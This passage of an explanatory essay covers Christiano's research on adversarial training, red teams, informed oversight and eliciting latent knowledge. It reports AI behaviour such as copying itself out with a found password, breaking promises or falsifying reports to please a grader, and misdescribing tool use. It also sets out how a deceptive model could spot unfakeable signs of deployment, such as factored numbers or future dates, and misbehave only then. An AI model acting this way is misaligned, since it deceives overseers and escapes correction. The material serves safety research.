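Christiano measured an algorithm by its probability of catastrophic failure and by the total reward it earns if no catastrophe happens. The agent should do about as well as the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, that never makes a catastrophic decision. For example, if the fastest way of driving earns an average reward of 0.95 but occasionally kills someone, and the best safe way earns 0.93, the agent only has to match 0.93. In a second version of the model, the agent first trains on a large batch of episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its behaviour afterwards counts.

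Christiano's learner can ask about any situation it can construct, before anything is at stake, whereas Plaut, Zhu and Russell's learner could ask its mentor only about situations it had actually reached. Christiano hoped that asking about constructed situations would avoid the strong statistical assumptions that machine learning usually needs to rule out catastrophes.

Christiano still assumed that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In the comments on *Learning with catastrophes*, Shah called this assumption somewhat strong. Suppose the judge looks only at outcomes, and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate. Then for any observation the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. For example, a pedestrian might fall from a bridge onto a car that is obeying every rule,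 and if the judge counts that as a catastrophe, no policy is safe.

Another commenter pointed out that the post already deals with such cases by counting a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to handle them. Shah replied that under these conditions the agent would learn to avoid causing foreseeable harm, which he described as robust corrigibility, rather than to prevent every catastrophe. A corrigible system is disposed to keep its operators informed and able to correct or stop it. The other commenter saw an advantage in this narrower aim, because an agent that had to prevent all catastrophes might spend most of its effort foreseeing them and neglect its work.

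Shah's point makes the assumption easier to accept, since a cautious driver can avoid terrible decisions even if no driver can avoid every accident. But it makes the judge's task harder, because the judge has to decide what the agent could have foreseen.

Shah had also asked whether developers need to train against catastrophes at all, since even a fairly weak corrigible agent would know enough to avoid them. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that this training may be necessary to make the agent corrigible. Without it, an agent might look corrigible on the training data but apply its intelligence to an unintended goal after release. Shah agreed.

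### Hardening an agent by exhaustive search

With unlimited access to the judge, the problem has a simple solution. Before each episode, developers "harden" the learning algorithm A as follows:

1. Run A in every possible environment and have the judge examine each transcript.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

The real episode begins only when a complete search finds nothing. Christiano argued that the process always gets to this point if A is a competent learner. The number of times it reaches step 2 is at most the time A needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

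The halving learner described earlier shows why. If it starts with 1,024 possible rules for telling safe actions from catastrophic ones, it makes at most ten mistakes, so the search can find at most ten catastrophic transcripts. Hardening makes these mistakes happen in simulation instead of at a critical moment after deployment.

Modern neural networks have no such bound. Training a network to avoid a new failure may also bring back an old one, which is a good reason to restart the search after every correction.

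Christiano considered the search in step 1 the big problem, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If an episode has 20 steps and the environment can present any of ten observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that simulated a billion episodes a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all, and one more step would multiply this by ten. A real car can receive far more than ten possible camera images. The search also has to cover every sequence, since the only catastrophic one may be the last one tried.

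### The game between agent and adversary

Christiano's practical alternative was to replace the exhaustive search with a second learning system, B, which plays the part of the environment. This is a form of adversarial training, which means repeatedly finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. Before each real episode, A and B play a game:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. A and B take turns. B chooses what A observes, and A chooses what to do, until they have produced a transcript.
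3. If the judge calls the transcript catastrophic, B has won. Add the transcript to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1, then go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise A has won. Add the transcript to B's training data with a reward of −1.
5. Add one to the counter and play again, until B has failed N times in a row. Then begin the real episode.

In the driving example, B might put a ball in the road, then a child running after it, then a lorry close behind the car. If A speeds up to get away from the lorry, B wins, and the count starts again.

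B is rewarded for any catastrophe, however improbable, whereas the adversarial synthesizer also had to consider how likely a case was. The game doesn't need a second agent like PAIRED's antagonist to show that a better result was possible, because Christiano assumed that some policy avoids every catastrophe, and the judge is supposed to reject implausible observations and blameless accidents. If the judge does this badly, B will learn to drop pedestrians from bridges, just as a hostile maze-builder learns to wall off the goal.

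N determines how many games B must lose in a row before the agent passes. Suppose B has a 1% chance of winning each game against the current agent. With N = 100, the agent passes 37% of the time despite its fault. With N = 500, it passes less than 1% of the time, but each real episode requires at least 500 simulated ones.

Even a very large N shows only that B can't beat the agent. Christiano wrote that he hoped, but did not show, that B would be good enough for its failure to mean that the real environment could not produce a catastrophe either. B may also stop improving once A has learned to handle its usual attacks. Almost every game then gives B a reward of −1, so B learns very little about which attacks came close.

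A commenter suggested adding a safeguard during real episodes too. A separate model would learn from the game to predict the judge's verdict. The agent would avoid actions that the model predicted the judge would call catastrophic, as well as plans that a small change would make catastrophic, such as skidding between two pedestrians. The model could make its predictions instantly, but like the distinguisher, it might be wrong about situations unlike those in its training.

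### How little a clean test record proves

The simplest alternative to using an adversary is to run the system many times on ordinary inputs. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. If p is one in a million, a million trials will show no failure about 37% of the time. Developers need about 3/p trials, or three million in this case, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

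*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) considers a self-driving car company for which one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car was worth releasing, and 300 million to be 95% confident.

The same difficulty arose with a simulated humanoid robot trained to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. A developer who ran 30,000 test episodes would have had a 76% chance of seeing no fall. Finding one failure by random testing sometimes took more computation than training the agent.

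OpenAI now tests language models before release by taking recent conversations with an existing model, removing the last reply and having the new model write it instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases this way in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Before looking at the held-out records of GPT-5.4 in use, they forecast how often the model would show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour.

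OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across these and earlier releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. OpenAI adds that a million-sample run is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The formula gives a 90% chance of missing it. If people then have 100 million conversations with the model, they should expect about ten such failures, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

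The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. With a perfect simulation, changes in what people asked would have put the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. This is encouraging for Christiano's plan to build future data from past data, at least in ordinary months, though OpenAI acknowledges that a new tool or a major world event could change the conversations much more.

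### Estimating the risk when the failure rate is unknown

Developers who have seen no failures do not know the failure rate p, but they can estimate the risk if they say how plausible they found each value of p before testing. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

Averaged over all these rates, the chance of k acceptable trials in a row is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). So the chance of n acceptable training steps is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that another m steps in deployment are acceptable too is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a clean deployment after a clean training run, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one failure is therefore

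m / (n + m + 1).

After a million acceptable training steps, the estimate depends on the length of deployment as follows.

| Steps in deployment | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% |

To keep the risk of failure at 1% over 100 million steps in deployment, developers would need 9.9 billion acceptable steps in training. If people use a system far more than its developers tested it, it will probably fail at some point.

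The uniform prior is pessimistic. Before any testing, it gives a failure rate above 50% the same chance as one below. If developers had good reason to believe the rate was 1 in 10 million, they would put the risk over a million steps at 10% instead of 50%. But they would need evidence for that rate beyond the million clean trials.

A system that can survive one failure is much safer. The chance of at least two failures is the first result multiplied by (m − 1)/(n + m). With a million training steps (n) and 10,000 deployment steps (m), the risk falls from 1% to about 1 in 10,000. This reduction doesn't apply to catastrophes, which are by definition failures the system can't survive.

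Both calculations assume independent trials and no distribution shift. Suppose a system always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up one in ten million test cases. A million tests will probably miss it. If the world changes so that the situation makes up one in a thousand cases, the failure rate rises ten-thousandfold, though the system hasn't changed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, warn that such a shift is especially likely when people choose inputs deliberately, such as prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

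Language models add another source of chance because they usually pick their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. An adversary may therefore find a question that can produce a harmful answer, see a harmless one and move on. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, asking 100 times reveals the problem only about 1% of the time. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect behaviour that nobody observed during development to become prominent simply because people use these models so much.

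### Testing dangerous situations more often

Developers can find rare failures faster by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal use. They can still estimate the failure rate in normal use through importance sampling, which gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the share of situation x in normal use and q(x) is its share in the tests. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of tests is an unbiased estimate of that rate.

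Suppose one journey in 1,000 is on ice, and a company makes half of its 1,000 test journeys icy. The car crashes on ten of the 500 icy journeys and on none of the others. Each crash counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 50,000 journeys. With ordinary test journeys, the company would have needed about 150,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

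The company in this example already knew that ice was dangerous. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a model to find dangerous situations, using records of earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often. Their adversary generated many starting positions and ran the agent from the one the model rated most likely to lead to failure. It typically took 33 episodes instead of 110,000 to find a fall by the humanoid robot, and 5 instead of 1,000 to find a crash in a driving simulator.

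This works if the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. A robot that often fell from awkward positions early in training will probably still have trouble with them. But an agent might become capable of deceiving its overseer only late in training, and its earlier mistakes would then be little help in predicting when it would do so.

A guess about which inputs are dangerous can help even if it is mostly wrong. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, considers a learner that can try catastrophic policies during an exploration phase, because the consequences are simulated or people only evaluate them. The learner must then choose one policy for real use. It also has a guess about which inputs are dangerous for each policy, and this guess must contain a "grain of truth".

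An ideal tester would draw only inputs on which the policy fails, in proportion to how often they occur. The guess has a grain of truth of 1% if it gives every input at least 1% of the probability that the ideal tester would. Each test then has at least a 1% chance of revealing a failure, so 300 tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. The number of tests needed depends on the quality of the guess, so it is the same whether dangerous inputs make up one in a thousand real cases or one in a billion.

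According to *Online Learning 2*, it may be very hard to find a guess that has a grain of truth for every policy and every input. The separation into two phases could also fail, because an AI system able to escape its training simulation could do real damage during exploration.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare behaviour in stages, without needing an initial guess. One fault they studied was writing extremely long answers. Their method starts with random prompts and keeps those that produce the longest answers. It then generates variations on these, keeps the ones that produce even longer answers, and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth of the prompts left after four stages produce answers over the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000. The method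 produced severe cases in all 12 models they tested and estimated their probability with as few as 200 evaluations.

These probabilities refer to an artificial population of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use. The method also requires a fault that comes in degrees, such as answers that are too long. A system that waits for one good opportunity to deceive its operators may show no milder version of the behaviour beforehand, in which case a staged search would have no intermediate failures to build on.

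Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating such probabilities on small language models. They established the true rates with about four billion random inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. For the rarest outputs, which occur about once in a billion inputs, that many random samples have a 1 in 15,000 chance of including even one case. Methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the output did better. But they succeed only if they find at least one such input, so estimating a risk this way is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training.

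### What a red team adds

People can guess at failures that wouldn't be predicted from records of past ones. In a comment on *Online Learning 2*, Christiano recommended using the term "red team" for a group of people, or a powerful and hopefully aligned AI, that acts as the adversary in adversarial training or development. He thought the original version of his post might have stretched the term too far and given too little credit to earlier researchers on adversarial training.

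In *Red teams* he proposed staging situations in which rebellion looks feasible to the system. Suppose an AI office assistant would copy itself to an outside server if it found an administrator's password. In ordinary testing it never finds one, so even ten million tests would not reveal this behavior. A red team that thinks of this possibility can leave a password in a simulated mailbox and see what the assistant does. If the assistant uses the password, the judge marks the transcript as catastrophic and developers add it to the training data.

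One staged test can therefore be more informative than any number of ordinary ones, provided the assistant believes the situation is real. If it can recognise a simulation, for example because real messages contain a cryptographic code that the team cannot forge, the training may only teach it to leave planted passwords alone.

In 2016 Christiano thought red teams were the most realistic long-term route to reliable systems. But he wrote in *Learning with catastrophes* that adversarial training had serious problems and that he did not think it could work on its own, though it seemed possible to combine it with other techniques.

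Christiano later illustrated the inadequacy by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 25th would then take about a year and the 35th about a thousand years. Searching a thousand times as fast would add only ten failures to what developers could find in a year. Since the real world is many times more complex than any training procedure, it will produce some of the failures they missed. Christiano responded by looking for ways to make the adversary's task easier instead of relying on a longer search.

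## Who judges the generated cases

When a red team or a synthesizer produces a hard case, someone still has to judge whether the model handled it badly. The lookalike invoice, for example, comes from an address one letter away from the supplier's. If the overseer misses the changed letter and approves the payment, every such invoice trains the system to pay a thief. An adversary rewarded only when the overseer objects gains nothing from these invoices, so it stops producing them, and the search moves away from failures the overseer cannot see.

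### Informed oversight

Informed oversight is the problem of giving the overseer enough information to judge the system's actions. The problem remains even if the overseer is intelligent and careful, because whether an action is bad may depend on information that only the system has.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano sketched how this could happen with an AI trained to design a computing cluster. The AI changes configuration files in ways that open security holes no person understands. It also sends an email that looks innocent but enlists an outside attacker, and the benchmarks people use to estimate the cluster's performance end up corrupted. An overseer who reads the email and looks at the benchmark results will give the AI a high rating, however carefully they read.

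Christiano wanted a judge more capable than the model. In February 2018 he wrote that methods for preventing rare catastrophic failures were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the system being trained. He thought safety researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a system smarter than its overseer.

Amplification is meant to supply this judge, since a person with many copies of the previous system can spend hours examining an action the new model chose in a second. Some copies could trace the effects of each changed file, and others could find out who received the email. Christiano also suggested letting the overseer share part of the new model's network, so the overseer could use what the model had already computed.

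A reader of Zhu's FAQ asked how an overseer that is only good on average could guarantee anything about the worst case. Christiano answered that the amplified overseer would spend about half its effort searching for an input that makes the current model turn against its operators. If the search fails 10% of the time, a tenth of the tests miss the fault, but this does not mean the model fails on a tenth of its inputs. Developers can repeat the test, and if the misses were independent, six tests in a row would all miss a fault only once in a million times.

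The reader objected that the overseer might do well on nearly every model and still fail on the one that matters. Christiano replied that the overseer trains on the current model repeatedly, so a persistent failure on that model would count as poor average performance. This helps only if the overseer could have learned to find the fault. If it lacks the information to do so, all six tests will miss the fault, and Christiano accepted that his approach fails in that case.

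### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano later tried to study the judge's task separately from the search for rare failures. *Low stakes alignment* defines the first problem by how much a single decision can matter. Let ρ be the largest difference that one output can make to the expected outcome, assuming the AI is aligned from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train on what happened. Over T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system should be at most on the order of

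ρ × k × √T.

Suppose an AI sorts a company's post, each mistake costs at most €1, and developers can retrain it after 1,000 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the limit over 100 million decisions is €10 million, or ten cents per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, the limit per decision falls to one cent. If a single mistake could bankrupt the company, ρ would be so large that the limit would guarantee nothing.

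Christiano argued that ordinary training on incoming data would achieve this if developers could score every decision perfectly. The theorem he relied on doesn't cover neural networks, but he expected a similar result to hold for them. The main difficulty left in the low-stakes problem is therefore scoring the decisions accurately.

That difficulty can cause harm even when stakes are low. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand the steps, they may approve each one while their situation steadily gets worse. One reader later argued that existing techniques are good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved, but this is convincing only for decisions that people can evaluate.

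Adversarial synthesis addresses the high-stakes problem, but judging each generated case requires a solution to the low-stakes problem. This is one reason Christiano worked on the low-stakes problem first. He expected finding a good objective to be much like finding a good specification for adversarial training, and he expected both to require people to know what the model knows.

### The guarded diamond

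*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces a hard test for any proposed judge. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating many devices in sequences too complicated for a person to follow. A model called the predictor takes the view from a camera in the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then carries out the sequence with the best predicted rating.

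A sequence that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or tampers with the camera will get as good a rating as one that keeps thieves out. More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently capable AI might defeat all of them. Yet the predictor must in some sense have taken the swap into account, since it correctly predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed giving the predictor a second output, called the reporter. The reporter answers questions about what is really happening. Developers can train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. They hope it will then answer honestly in situations people can't follow.

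Two very different reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, would pass this training. Asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
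|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief replaces it with a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in the third kind of case, where a person watching the video gets the answer wrong. Suppose a synthesizer produces 10,000 cases of the first two kinds, and both reporters answer them all correctly. If it adds 100 perfect fakes and the same person labels them, the human simulator matches all 10,100 labels and the direct translator matches only 10,000, so more data of this sort would train the model to be less honest.

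### Labels from someone who knows more

Generated cases have one advantage over real ones because whoever constructs a case may know what is in it. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the result. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

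This rules out some bad reporters, but not one that checks for all 100 weaknesses. That reporter still uses only human concepts. It will get every training case right, then miss an attack that depends on an undiscovered property of transistors.

Developers could next use amplification to teach the operator more. Even assuming that the assistants were honest and worked as well as possible, Christiano and colleagues thought training might find useful knowledge much more efficiently than any process of explaining it step by step. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. If explanation takes too much compute, the overseer ends up knowing less than the model, and developers have to choose between an uncompetitive system and one they can't check.

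"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses searching directly for the description of the world that would best help people predict the videos. That description might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, in which case people could not use it to label the cases.

Since better data did not solve the problem, researchers looked for ways to favour the direct translator when both reporters score equally well. One idea was to reward answers that vary more, because the human simulator says "yes" to both real diamonds and perfect fakes. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a dishonest reporter could also get this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations consistent with what the camera shows.

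These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues rejected a method if they could describe a plausible situation in which it failed, however unlikely. They did not show that real models become human simulators, and thought it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a convincing story of failure.

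### Malign failures and an easier standard

A judge may not need to get everything right. In 2018 Christiano distinguished benign failures, which are honest mistakes, from malign ones, in which a system applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. If the vault's AI jams a door because it misread a sensor, the failure is benign, but faking the camera picture to get a better rating would be malign. He mainly wanted to prevent malign failures, and said this narrower aim was important to his optimism.

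Christiano admitted that the line between making an honest mistake and working against a person is not always clear. If a system predicts a person's preferences slightly wrongly and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies that prediction, the mistake leads it to work capably against them.

Christiano hoped to draw a sharper line by asking for corrigible behaviour instead of optimal behaviour. The overseer would have to understand all the alternatives to recognise the best way of guarding a diamond, but it could keep the AI corrigible by rejecting every plan that interferes with the cameras. Some of those plans would be harmless, such as cleaning a lens, but the AI can usually do its job without them. Christiano described this as leaving an extremely wide safety margin around catastrophic behaviour. He hoped that a model could keep this margin without becoming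 much harder to train, and that developers could reliably identify the models that keep it.

A commenter doubted that anyone could separate avoiding catastrophe from the rest of a difficult task. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe requires good judgment at every step, and many small errors caused by the same misunderstanding can add up. Christiano replied that he was trying to exclude only failures of alignment, so a corrigible adviser might still give bad advice about a war.

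The margin also does not remove the need for informed oversight, because an overseer cannot reject every plan that interferes with the cameras unless it can tell which ones do.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky doubted that training could produce such a margin. In the comments on Zhu's FAQ, he objected that Christiano kept reasoning as if a system trained to do X would do X. He expected it to do X most of the time but to have "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical to a person but make the system do something else. Adversarial examples that fool image classifiers are a familiar case. Yudkowsky thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove these faults. A powerful system would also run into them often, because its search for effective plans leads it to unusual inputs.

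He had a separate objection to corrigibility. He imagined a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, although it is 3 × 17, and acts on this belief even when doing so is to its disadvantage, but has no other defect. He thought such a mind could exist, but that developers would be very unlikely to produce one by training on examples of what would follow if 51 were prime, because almost everything else a capable mind learns would conflict with the belief. He considered it similarly unnatural for a mind to keep deferring to people who think very differently from it.

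Christiano replied that developers can keep training on whatever strange inputs the system generates, so ordinary mistakes get corrected. The hard case is a mistake that dismantles the correction process. He argued that a model could avoid such mistakes without matching human intentions exactly, as long as it never chose actions well suited to breaking its own training, and he thought a large range of models would satisfy this. He asked how much larger a model would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input, and was not relying on a model that was corrigible in one situation to remain so in another.

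This answer makes generated cases more important, because if developers do not count on good behaviour carrying over to new situations, they have to find the situations where it would fail.

Yudkowsky also expected a complicated recursive scheme to need many attempts, and feared that an early failure would be fatal. Christiano answered that developers could experiment beforehand on smaller systems whose failures are harmless. He compared a good alignment method to a cryptography library, which takes effort to write but stays secure as computers get faster if users choose larger security settings. He put the chance that alignment is this kind of problem at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was over 90% confident that it is not.

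Christiano guessed that about half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky concerned amplification, and the other half whether anything like today's training methods could give a worst-case guarantee. His later work moved some way towards Yudkowsky's view of amplification. Yudkowsky had argued that much of intelligence, such as the intuition a Go player gains from practice, never appears in explicit steps that an overseer could inspect. The vault example depends on a similar gap between what training finds and what people can explain. The disagreement about worst-case guarantees is harder to resolve by experiment, because passing every test cannot prove that a model has no squiggles.

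### Models that learn what the judge rewards

Training a model for X can instead teach it to do whatever it believes its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves like one that shares their aim. The two models resemble the human simulator and the direct translator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told such models apart experimentally by changing their beliefs about the grader.

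The researchers had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each new belief, including news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained the model under study on them. They did not put the belief in the prompt, because a capable model might take it for a test. The documents described what somebody wanted but never showed an AI complying, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

A single new belief was not enough. A model that learns its grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and taught them opposite conflicts. In one, the grader wanted a style and another party wanted the alternative. In the other, the two preferences were reversed. The measure was

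(how often the model uses the style when the grader wants it) − (how often it uses it when the other party does).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from an OpenAI training run for the model o3 that included no safety training. The first tests used three harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader over each of the users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law grew during training. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

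In the next test, a supervisor made the model promise not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. In the documents, the grader rewarded completed tasks, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
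| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. It became mostly honest only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator.

Checks on models with known habits mostly supported the method. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, compared with 2. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

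The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Teaching a model false beliefs may also change it in unintended ways. But the difference between 16 and 78 points is large, and Højmark and colleagues found no other explanation that accounted for the overall trend.

In Christiano's programme, an approval-directed agent is supposed to act on its prediction of the overseer's rating, so following the judge is not in itself a fault. How much harm it does depends on who the judge is. The grader in these documents was an automated program that scored code, whereas Christiano wanted a well-informed group that would notice a broken promise and object to it.

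Højmark and colleagues give an example of the difference in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Generating more cases does little to stop a model from learning to predict the grader's verdict instead of pursuing the developers' aim. If the grader is right about a new case, a model that predicts its verdict gets full reward, so training doesn't correct it. Only cases where the grader is wrong can distinguish this model from one that pursues the developers' aim, and in those cases training rewards the model that follows the grader.

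## When a model can tell that a case is artificial

Training can also fail when the overseer judges every generated case correctly. A model that recognises generated cases can behave well on all of them and earn full reward, and training then does nothing to change how it would behave elsewhere. The main argument against relying on synthesis runs as follows:

1. A model might behave well whenever a case could be a test, and badly only when it is sure that the case is real.
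2. Some real situations have features that the model can recognise but nobody can fake.
3. Therefore, good behaviour on every generated case does not show that the model will behave well in reality.

A model that passes may be safe, but evaluators can't confirm this by collecting more good transcripts, because an honest model and a patient, dishonest one would produce the same transcripts.

Features that nobody can fake matter because they let a model be certain that a case is real. Suppose a red team stages 999 false opportunities to steal money for every real one, and a dishonest model can't tell them apart. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the money, and otherwise the overseer finds out. The model should hold back unless the gain from success is more than 999 times the loss from being discovered. But if real opportunities have a feature that the red team cannot copy, the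 model can ignore every opportunity without it, however many false ones the red team adds.

### Easy to check, hard to produce

Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes one step. Finding those factors from 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, and the gap grows enormously for larger numbers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. A laptop could check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, but nobody had found the correct factors when Christiano used the number as an example.

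Christiano imagined a model that behaves badly when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 and well at all other times. Even an adversary that understands this rule perfectly cannot produce a transcript of the bad behavior in adversarial training, because it would have to write down the factors. Somebody may publish them after the model is released, and the model would then misbehave when it saw them.

The condition in his other example has since been met. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some different files must share one, and cryptographers call such a pair a collision. When Christiano wrote about red teams in 2016, nobody had published a SHA-1 collision. In February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published one. Finding it took about 2⁶³ runs of the function, though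 checking it takes only two. A model that misbehaved only when shown a collision could have passed every test in 2016 and failed the next year, once anyone could download the two files.

Christiano called the RSA example silly, and ordinary training seems unlikely to produce that exact rule, since the rule has no effect during training and so training neither rewards nor penalises it. The danger is more plausible in a model that has its own aims and works out when it can safely pursue them. Such a model could act on any convincing evidence that it has left training, without needing a built-in rule about one number.

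In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger, whom Christiano mentored at OpenAI, generalised the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. If a model learned from web text, for instance, the date may be a good clue to whether it is still in training. A red team can type a future date, but it can't write that year's news or quote its share prices correctly.

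Hubinger also considered conditions that may be impossible to meet. A model might contain a rule triggered only by a file whose fingerprint, under the newer hash function SHA-512, is all zeros. Cryptographers expect such a file exists, but nobody has proved it. An adversary that found this rule inside a model could not show that any file would trigger it.

### What would remain if nothing gave a test away

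Suppose developers could remove every detectable difference between training and use. A dishonest model could still misbehave at random and hope that its first bad action comes after release. Hubinger worked out how much risk this would leave. If the model behaves well with probability p at each step, its chance of getting through n training steps unnoticed and then misbehaving at least once in m steps of deployment is

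pⁿ × (1 − pᵐ).

This is highest when pᵐ = n/(n + m). If such a model gets through training, it has an m/(n + m) chance of misbehaving in deployment, which is almost exactly the earlier estimate from a uniform prior. If deployment is much shorter than training, training would expose such a model about 63% of the time.

Developers could limit the damage from a dishonest model by testing it heavily and using it sparingly, but only if it cannot recognise tests. Christiano's replies to the recognition argument are mostly ways to make real and generated cases harder to tell apart.

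### Blurring and abstraction

Since a red team cannot copy some features of real inputs, Christiano suggested removing those features before the model sees the inputs. The censor in his synthesis scheme would learn what to hide. A simpler filter could distort every input slightly, for example by adding noise to images or rewording emails.

Suppose a filter flips each bit of every input with 1% probability. A factor of RSA-2048 is about 1,024 bits long, so it has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting through unchanged. But if the model receives five copies with independent errors, it can take the majority value of each bit and recover the whole factor about 99% of the time. A famous factorisation would appear in far more than five news stories. A filter strong enough to prevent this would also corrupt bank account numbers, software and anything else that has to be exact.

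Abstract descriptions avoid part of this problem. Another system reads the raw message and gives the model a description, such as "This message contains two numbers whose product is RSA-2048." A red team can write that sentence without factoring anything. If the model never sees raw data, in training or in use, it cannot check whether the factorisation is real.

The same problem can then arise in the system that writes the descriptions. It sees raw data, so it could have a hidden condition of its own. It might describe real cases in slightly different words that the model learns to recognise. Developers could use a simple, well-understood program instead, but it would miss much of what matters in an ordinary email. Christiano faced the same trade-off with meta-execution, which lets almost no copy of the agent see a whole input. Abstraction looks most useful where developers can list the relevant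 facts in advance, as they can for invoices but not for diplomacy.

The abstraction described here changes what the model sees in real use. Christiano's later proposal, pseudo-inputs, uses descriptions only to look for failures and leaves the model's real inputs unchanged.

### Short horizons and stronger red teams

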